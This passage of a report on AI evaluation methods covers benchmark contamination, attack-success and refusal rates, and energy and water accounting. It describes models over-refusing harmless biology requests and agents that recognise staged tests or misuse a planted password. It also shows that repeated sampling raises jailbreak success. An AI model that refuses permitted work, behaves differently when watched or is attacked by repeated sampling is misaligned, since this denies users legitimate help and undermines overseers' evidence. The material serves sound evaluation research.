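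A canary string is a unique series of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them. The filter works only if developers apply it, and it misses questions that someone has copied to another website without the string. OpenAI also recommends protecting published files with a password. For tasks taken from public software projects, neither measure hides the original fix, which remains on the project's pages.

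ISED recommends keeping part of each benchmark private and comparing the model's scores on the two parts. Suppose the authors of a 500-question test publish 400 questions and keep back 100 chosen at random. If a model scores 88% on the public part and 74% on the private part, the standard error of the 14-point gap is:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.047

The 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 23 points, which is strong evidence of contamination. A gap of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. With a larger private part, evaluators could detect smaller gaps, but outsiders could check fewer of the questions. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the test. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

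Private questions can also leak during testing. When an evaluator sends them to a developer's service, the developer could keep a copy and work out the answers. Fresh questions avoid this problem for a while, but OpenAI notes that it takes a lot of resources to have experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results.

ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping test data private and running the tests, and NIST's planned programme uses such blind data. A government institute that already holds hazardous test material in confidence could keep ordinary test questions private in the same way. It could also let a second, independent institute inspect the questions and re-run the test to find errors without making the questions public. Everyone else would still have to trust the two institutes' judgement that the questions were sound.

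## Why safety test results are hard to compare

Evaluators usually report safety test results as an attack success rate (how often attempts to get around a model's refusals work) or a refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines). They may calculate the refusal rate for harmful requests, harmless ones or both. Each rate depends on which requests the evaluator counts as harmful, how many attempts each request gets, the model's sampling settings, and who judges the replies.

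In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates make no more sense than comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. They say a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

### Which requests count as harmful

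Some lists of "harmful" requests contain many harmless ones. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. The models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of these when there was no attempt to get round refusals. One request asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, and it is hard to see which policy an answer would break. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken them as a sign that the models failed to follow the policy.

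Suppose 30 of the 100 requests on a list are harmless. A model that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 handles every request correctly, but its attack success rate is 30%.

### Success within k attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of working and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

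P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The model is the same in every row, so a result from 100 attempts can't be compared with a result from a single attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may rewrite a request after each refusal, which can make later attempts more likely to work. Nearly identical attempts may all fail for the same reason, so repeating them adds little. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 100 requests on each attempt, and another always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model's rate is about 63% and the second's is still 1%. Evaluators can't calculate the success rate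 for many attempts from the single-attempt rate, so they have to measure it at several numbers of attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests, repeating each one 100 times with the same wording. An LLM judge had found no harmful help when the model answered each request once, but with 100 replies per request, it found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests.

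### A finding that another team re-ran

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. They also reported that some sampling settings made models more vulnerable. For their own method, they drew 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and judged the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the established method, they judged a single reply.

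Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, but drew 49 replies to each request under every setting. A single reply was harmful about 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of 49 replies was harmful rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to produce a harmful reply on any one attempt, but more requests had a small chance of doing so instead of practically none, and a 2% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 49 attempts.

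The re-run confirmed that drawing many varied replies makes these models more vulnerable, but did not support the claim that certain settings make a single reply much riskier. Chouldechova and colleagues needed new runs to find this out because existing logs were not detailed enough.

They also tested repetition without any special method, sending a Llama 2 model the 160 requests written by Chu and colleagues 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges and some of the requests are harmless, so the 5-point gap means little. But anyone who claims that a new method works should first show that it beats asking the same question just as many times.

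### Settings that reverse a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues compared two published methods, here called A and B, on Vicuna, another small open model. They then changed the number of replies each method could use:

| | Original settings | Changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 32% (one reply per request) | 66% (five replies) |
| Method B | 64% (up to 25 replies) | 16% (up to five replies) |

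Method B leads by 32 points in one column and trails by 50 in the other. With 50 requests, these gaps are about three and six standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, although the team did not repeat the runs. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because changing it also reduced the number of separate searches that method B could start. Even when two methods use the same number of replies, one may need far more computation to prepare each attempt.

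Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to publishing one success rate for a method that has many possible settings. They tested two methods, here called C and D, on 100 requests:

| Method and model | Settings tested | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Requests that succeeded under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
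| C, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| C, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% |
| D, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| D, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% |

A paper could truthfully report 81%, 16% or 100% for method C on Mistral-7B. Maple and colleagues want all three, along with a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

sensitivity = (best − mean) / best

For method C on Mistral-7B, this is (81 − 16) / 81 = 0.80. A value near 0 would mean all the settings worked about equally well.

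The mean can also mislead. On Mistral-7B the overall mean was 16%, but six of the 36 settings averaged 66% and the other 30 averaged 6%. An evaluator could also lower the mean by adding more settings that don't work. The last column is useful to a defender who expects attackers to try every setting, but it is based on 36 attempts per request, so it isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate. Repeating the best setting 36 times might also have produced some of the increase.

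Changes to the text around a request can also affect test results. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with and without a standing instruction to be harmless, and with and without an instruction about how to begin the reply. Even small changes of this kind shifted success rates by statistically significant amounts. They also reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their success rates in more depth.

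### Who judges the reply

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that". It counts any reply without one of these phrases as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared such a list with a trained classifier and an LLM judge, which scored how specific and convincing each reply was. They applied eight methods to three models and 50 requests, or 150 cases per method. The table includes method A from above and two others, here called E and F:

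| Method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| F | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| A | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Method E ranks first of the eight methods when scored by the phrase list or the classifier, and last when scored by the LLM judge. The team read 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request, so the two high scores for method E are clearly wrong. The classifier gives methods A and F much lower scores than the LLM judge does, so it is not simply more lenient. Nguyen and colleagues could not calculate how often each judge was wrong because they did not have human labels for each reply.

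Other teams have checked LLM judges against human labels, with very different results:

- *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that accept spoken input, reports 500 replies that people labelled without knowing the judge's verdict. The judge agreed with them on 454 (91%).
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports an audit of 240 replies. Two raters settled on a clear label for only 132 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 103 of these (78%) and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 102 (77%).
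- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was little better than the 50% that guessing would achieve.

These figures differ largely because the samples do. The 240 replies deliberately include many on which automatic judges had disagreed. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do much better on all the replies from an ordinary test. The result is still bad news for attack success rates, because flagged replies are the ones that evaluators count. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

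Human labels also depend on how a study defines a harmful reply. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong and would not have worked. Nguyen and colleagues' judge gave vague or unconvincing replies a low score. A confident but useless answer could therefore count as harmful in the first study but get a low score in the second.

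### How judging errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect an attack success rate. Let a be the true share of harmful replies, h the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is:

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies:

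| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies caught (h) | 76% | 90% |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B appears 14 points less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misjudged a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

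Judging errors matter most when a model is nearly safe. The judge in *SARSteer* missed 3 of 186 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. If the same judge graded a model that gave harmful replies 5% of the time, the measured rate would be about 18%:

0.984 × 0.05 + 0.137 × 0.95 = 0.179

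An evaluator who knows h and f can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f) = (0.179 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137) = 0.05

This works only if the evaluator measured h and f on similar replies. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and method.

Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with a method that draws up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, the method had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

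Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges were almost unanimous but wrong. Using only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but such a test may leave out subtler kinds of harm, such as propaganda. Limited money is better spent having people label a random sample of replies from every model in the comparison, including some that the judge considered safe.

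### Why refusing more is not always safer

A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests but be useless. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models tell risky biology requests from harmless ones. The team wrote 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set describe the same kind of protein research but differ in their target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms or toxins. The team calls the last group dual-use, meaning the work could serve legitimate research or cause harm. They sent each request to every model five times in May 2026. They also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse.

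The table shows refusal rates for six of the models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a larger gap means the model distinguishes better between the two kinds of request.

| Model | All three groups | Harmless | Dual-use | Gap, dual-use minus harmless | Gap, clearly harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 23.4 |
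| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 42.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 92.2 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate but refuses harmless requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh of the 19 models by overall refusal rate but has the largest gap between its refusal rates for dual-use and harmless requests. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, mostly because Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the increase does not show that Opus 4.7 is safer.

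The dual-use gap is based on the assumption that a model should refuse dual-use requests, which is debatable. One such request is for help designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to decide which refusals were justified. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks permissive because its overall refusal rate is low, but it does almost as well as Grok on the clearly harmful requests.

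Refusal rates also depend on how a refusal is defined. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help, with caveats or omissions, in 64% of its replies to dual-use requests, and the refusal rate counts none of these. *RefusalBench* gives two conflicting definitions of its main measure. Both include direct refusals, but one adds empty or off-topic replies and the other adds replies that deflect the request. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use requests would be 31% under one definition and 42% under the other.

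The team had to switch definitions in a follow-up test because of a faulty LLM judge. Two of the three original judges were unavailable, and one of the replacements labelled 58% of replies as empty or off-topic, while the other two judges applied that label to 17% and 11% of the same replies. When the researchers read some of the replies that the faulty judge had labelled this way, they found long technical answers.

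### A biology trial with several possible headlines

Developers also test whether models know things that could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score does not show that the model would enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some safeguards turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

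Before the trial, the team registered completing all three core tasks as its main endpoint. The table compares the result for that endpoint with the results of other analyses. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Analysis | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint, all participants | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
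| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the models' favour if the models had no effect. Depending on which row it used, a newspaper could report that AI gave beginners no help, that it significantly improved one laboratory skill, or that it made success 1.4 times as likely.

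The main endpoint deserves the most weight because the team chose it before seeing the results. But only nine people completed all three tasks, so this comparison is very imprecise. Its interval ranges from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling, so it does not show that the models were useless.

The significant result for growing cells is weaker evidence than it appears. The team compared the groups on four tasks. If the models had no effect on any of them and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be about 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%. The analysis of regular attenders also leaves out 25 people, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups.

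The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data because it combines results from every task in one statistical model. The team chose this analysis after finding that few participants had completed the tasks. The estimate's interval includes 1, so the models may have made no difference, but the probability of a positive effect is about 86% under the statistical model. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, which is further evidence of a modest benefit. Taken together, the results probably mean that mid-2025 models helped beginners somewhat, by an uncertain amount, and did not enable many of them to complete the whole procedure.

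A test on computers gave a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports accuracy of about 5% for beginners without access to models and just over 17% for those with it, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between their results isn't a precise estimate of how much harder laboratory work is. But Hong and colleagues saw some reasons for a gap, as the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

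### When a model recognises the test

Some safety evaluations place a model in a staged scenario to see how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give an agent a job at an invented company, leave a manager's password in a shared file and count how often the agent uses it without permission. The evaluator wants to know what the agent would do in a real company. If the model behaves differently because it recognises the scenario as a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

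Suppose the agent misuses the password in 4 of 200 runs, or 2%. If it recognised the test in 160 runs and behaved well in all of them, the four failures occurred in the other 40 runs, a rate of 10%. In general:

measured rate = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, b₁ is its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b₀ is its rate in the rest. The rate in real use may be closer to b₀, but the evaluator observes only the combined figure. A second team that runs the same scenario should also get about 2%, so reproducing the result doesn't reveal any difference between behaviour in the test and in real use.

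Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. If the model treats the scenario as a puzzle, it may use the password because it assumes that finding it was the point. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognized the test therefore can't simply adjust the rate upwards.

Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report the runs that contain them separately. This separation is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. METR's worry about models that learn to hide their cheating applies here too. The scenarios that a model recognises may also be the least realistic, so the two sets of runs can differ in other ways.

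Another approach is to run a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenario. A difference in behaviour would suggest that recognising the test matters, but ordinary changes in wording can also affect behaviour. In the follow-up test by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 42% and 62% of the same harmless biology requests, depending on the system message. The evaluator would therefore need several versions at each level of realism to separate the effect of recognition from that of wording.

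## How energy, carbon and water figures are calculated

A company calculates energy use per prompt by dividing the electricity its machines use by the number of prompts they serve. It can then convert the result into carbon emissions and water use. Every step involves a choice, so published estimates for similar requests can differ by a factor of ten.

### From power draw to a single request

Energy is power multiplied by time. An AI chip that draws 500 watts for one hour uses 500 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The energy per request is:

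energy = (chips + host machines + idle machines) × PUE / number of requests

Host machines are the ordinary processors and memory that feed the AI chips, and idle machines are spares on standby. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power conversion add 20% to the electricity the computers use.

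Two further formulas convert energy into carbon and water:

carbon = energy × grid intensity + share of hardware emissions

water = energy before overhead × on-site factor + energy × off-site factor

Grid intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kWh, expressed as carbon dioxide. The on-site factor is the water that the cooling system evaporates per kWh, and the off-site factor is the water that power stations consume per kWh.

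The table follows an invented server with eight chips that answers 24,000 requests in an hour:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 × 500 W × 1 hour | 4.0 kWh |
| Host machine | measured | 1.5 kWh |
| Share of idle machines | measured | 0.5 kWh |
| Overhead at a PUE of 1.2 | 6.0 kWh × 0.2 | 1.2 kWh |
| **Energy per request** | 7.2 kWh / 24,000 | **0.30 Wh** |
| Carbon from electricity | 0.30 Wh × 350 g/kWh | 0.105 g |
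| Carbon from making the chips | 8 × 13 g per hour / 24,000 | 0.004 g |
| On-site water | 6.0 kWh × 1.0 L/kWh / 24,000 | 0.25 mL |
| Off-site water | 7.2 kWh × 1.3 L/kWh / 24,000 | 0.39 mL |

### The system boundary

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity behind text prompts to Google's Gemini app in May 2025. They published one figure with a wide boundary and another that imitates earlier benchmark studies:

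| Component | Wide boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| **Total** | **0.24 Wh** | **0.10 Wh** |

Counting only the chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. The narrow figure is lower still because it uses only the most efficient 10% of data centres. Even the 0.24 Wh figure leaves out model training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

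Researchers who can measure only the chips' energy use often multiply it to account for the energy used by everything else. The Google figures imply a multiplier of about 1.7. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment and another 1.2 for the building, for a combined multiplier of 2.09. Chip energy use of 0.14 Wh therefore becomes 0.24 Wh with Google's multiplier and 0.29 Wh with the combined one.

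### Median or mean, short or long

Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is based on model averages rather than the energy use of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking. A one-line question and a long document are therefore assigned the same energy use if they go to the same model.

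Suppose 60% of prompts go to a model that averages 0.2 Wh, 30% to one that averages 0.5 Wh and 10% to one that averages 5 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, while the mean is 0.77 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean a poor guide to a typical prompt. The median is reasonable for a user who wants to know about one prompt, but calculating the service's total consumption requires the mean. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts here would underestimate electricity use by almost three-quarters.

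Longer answers also use more energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, generated answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens while being trained to reason. If energy per token stayed constant, a 10,000-token answer would use 25 times as much energy as a 400-token answer.

According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a model ten times as big has roughly ten times the environmental impact for the same number of tokens. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports chip energy measurements ranging from 0.06 Wh to 3,426 Wh per thousand queries, depending on the model and task.

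### How many requests share a chip

Requests in the same batch share the work of reading the model's weights from memory. When few requests arrive, the chip still draws a lot of power, but fewer users share it. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, sent the same 2,400 prompts to several models on a single Nvidia H100 chip at different rates. Dividing their totals by 2,400 gives the chip energy per prompt:

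| Model | All at once | Eight per second | One per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.001 Wh | 0.015 Wh | 0.067 Wh |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.008 Wh | 0.020 Wh | 0.149 Wh |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.014 Wh | 0.024 Wh | 0.161 Wh |

The 7-billion-parameter model uses about 20 times as much energy per prompt at the slowest request rate as at the fastest. The rate also affects comparisons between models. The 13-billion-parameter model uses 83% more energy than the 7-billion one when all the prompts arrive together, but only 8% more when they arrive one per second.

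Energy benchmarks make different assumptions about how many requests a model processes at once. The AI Energy Score, a public rating of open models, processes one request at a time (a batch size of one) so that every model faces the same conditions. ML.ENERGY, an academic benchmark, tries to imitate a busy commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two measurement methods gave results of about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, a sixfold difference. They expect a batch size of one to overstate the energy use of a large service. This is probably right, but this setting may suit a company that runs its own model for a few employees.

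### Local grid or purchased clean energy

Companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply the data centres. The market-based method gives the company credit for the clean energy it buys, even though its machines draw on the same grid as other users. Google's location-based intensity for 2024 was 345 g/kWh, and its clean energy purchases reduced the market-based figure to 94 g/kWh.

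Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based intensity, so the electricity for the median prompt accounts for 0.023 g. Hardware manufacture and direct emissions add 0.010 g, for a total of 0.033 g. With the location-based intensity, the electricity would account for 0.083 g and the total would be 0.093 g, almost three times as high.

The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also affects trends. Google reports that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in a year, while energy fell 33-fold. Part of the difference comes from its purchases of clean power, because the market-based intensity it used fell by 30% (from 135 to 94 g/kWh) while the location-based intensity fell by 6%. The market-based method follows an established international standard and rewards companies for buying clean power. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*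 (2025) objects that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. Publishing both figures would let readers separate the effect of a company's purchases from the carbon intensity of its local grids.

The share for hardware manufacture is much less certain. Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its chips, so Morrison, Na and colleagues borrowed an estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight of them, or 463 kg per chip. They spread this over every hour of a four-year life:

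463 kg / (4 × 8,760 hours) = 0.013 kg per hour

If the chip did useful work for only half of those hours, the share for each useful hour would double.

### Water at the data centre and at the power station

Google's published 0.26 mL per prompt covers only water that its data centres consume. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy before overhead by 1.15 litres per kWh. (The rounded energy figures give 0.25 mL.)

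Morrison, Na and colleagues counted only the water that power stations consume, which is almost the reverse of Google's method. They set the on-site factor to zero because their data centres cool the machines with a closed loop. For power stations, they used 1.29 litres per kWh for a site in Texas and 3.10 for one in Iowa. As an illustration, adding power-station water at these rates would raise the figure for Google's prompt from 0.26 mL to about 0.6 mL with the Texas rate or 1.0 mL with the Iowa rate. Under Google's boundary, the water figure for their own models would have included only the water used to make the hardware.

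Even a single study can apply the method inconsistently. Morrison, Na and colleagues explain that hydroelectric plants lose water to evaporation, but they recorded zero water use for a model trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectric power.

A data centre that switches from water to air cooling may lower its on-site water figure but use more electricity. Google uses water for cooling partly because it saves electricity.

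### Comparing company figures

OpenAI's figures come from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mistral, a French developer, published a life-cycle study the following month. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

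| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | median Gemini text prompt | average ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from Le Chat |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | not given |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Grid method | market-based | not given | location-based |
| Hardware manufacture | in carbon only | not given | in carbon and water |

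OpenAI's electricity figure for a ChatGPT query is 42% higher than Google's for a Gemini prompt, but the two are hard to compare because Google gives a median and OpenAI an average, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its average includes. If OpenAI counted only the chips, Google's multiplier would raise its figure to about 0.58 Wh. Altman also did not define a query, which could include images or long reasoning. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomes the number but notes that the statement leaves out a lot. Elsworth and colleagues consider a comparison impossible.

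The gap between Google's and Mistral's carbon figures is easier to narrow. Mistral's 1.14 g is about 35 times Google's unrounded 0.033 g. Using Google's location-based intensity reduces the ratio to about 12, so the choice of grid method accounts for much of the apparent difference. Some of the rest may come from which hardware emissions are counted, because Mistral's study includes the construction of data centres. The two companies' models, answer lengths and batch sizes also differ, and Google does not state the length of its median answer. The remaining 12-fold gap therefore can't show which company runs its models more efficiently.

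Mistral's water figure, 45 mL, is 173 times Google's. Adding power-station water to Google's figure, using the Texas or Iowa factor, would reduce the ratio to between 45 and 80. Mistral also counts water used in manufacturing, which Google leaves out, but Mistral does not state in its post how much of the 45 mL this represents.

Mistral's carbon figure of 1.14 g includes emissions from making servers, so dividing it by a grid's carbon intensity would not give Mistral's electricity use. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because it had to estimate the impact of making the chips.

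These figures are far below the 3 Wh per ChatGPT request that many newspapers have repeated. Luccioni and colleagues traced that number to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied ten by Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. (Elsworth and colleagues describe a 3 Wh estimate from 2023 as a calculation from chip specifications and assumed answer lengths, so the number may have more than one origin.)

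### What it takes to train a model

Developers who disclose training emissions usually report only the final run of each released model. Before that run, they test settings and data mixtures on many other runs, some of which fail. Two studies of the Allen Institute's own models measured these development runs as well:

| Emissions, in tonnes | Models up to 13B (2025) | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B (2026) |
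|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 | 647 |
| Development | 159 | 2,757 |
| Generating training data | not listed | 675 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 172 |
| **Total** | **493** | **4,251** |
| Water, in thousands of litres | 2,769 | 15,887 |

Olmo 3 used about 12.3 million kWh of electricity in total. An estimate that counted only the final runs would include 15% of its emissions.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* states that development took 82.2% of the computing time for Olmo 3 (excluding data generation), up from about 50% in the earlier study. These percentages are not comparable, because the 50% is development divided by final training (159 / 312), while the 82.2% is development divided by the total of both. Development's share of total emissions, calculated the second way for both studies, rose from 34% to 81%, a larger increase than the paper claims.

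Olmo 3's reported total emissions are almost nine times those in the earlier study, but part of the increase comes from a change in method. The earlier study counted only the chips' electricity and the building's overhead, while the later one multiplied by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment. Applying the same multiplier to the earlier study would raise its total to about 840 tonnes, making Olmo 3's emissions about five times as high.

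Development takes up so much of the total because modern training has several stages, each with its own experiments. Development used 68.5% of the computing time for the initial training on general text, and over 91% for each later stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell also cite an analysis of company finances, which estimates that final runs account for only 10–23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. Spending is not the same as electricity use, but this suggests that Olmo 3's high share for development is not unusual.

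The same study found that turning the shared 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as turning it into an instruction-following model. Generating practice answers used 87% of that energy. Training the base model took far more energy than either version's extra training, so when the base is included, the final runs for the reasoning version used only about 6% more energy in total.

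Both studies measured the power draw of chips during training, which is better than assuming that they always run at full power. In one run, the average draw was over 600 watts, out of a maximum of 700, during active training and fell to just over 100 watts whenever the software saved a copy of the model. Some other inputs are rougher. A different supercomputer generated the Olmo 3 training data, but the published carbon and water totals for generating it match the Texas site's overhead, grid and water factors.

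A company could add a share of training's impact to each request, but the result would depend on how often people use the model. Olmo 3's training emissions would add 0.43 g to each request if spread over 10 billion requests, many times Google's figure for a whole prompt, but only 0.004 g if spread over a trillion. Nobody knows the final number of requests while a model is still in use, so Mistral AI recommends publishing training and per-request impacts separately. Its own post is unclear on this point. The company describes 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training its Large 2 model but also writes that the model generated this impact "after 18 months of usage".

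### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Disclosure has declined since 2022, so outsiders often have to estimate training emissions from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. A common rule is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For an invented model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

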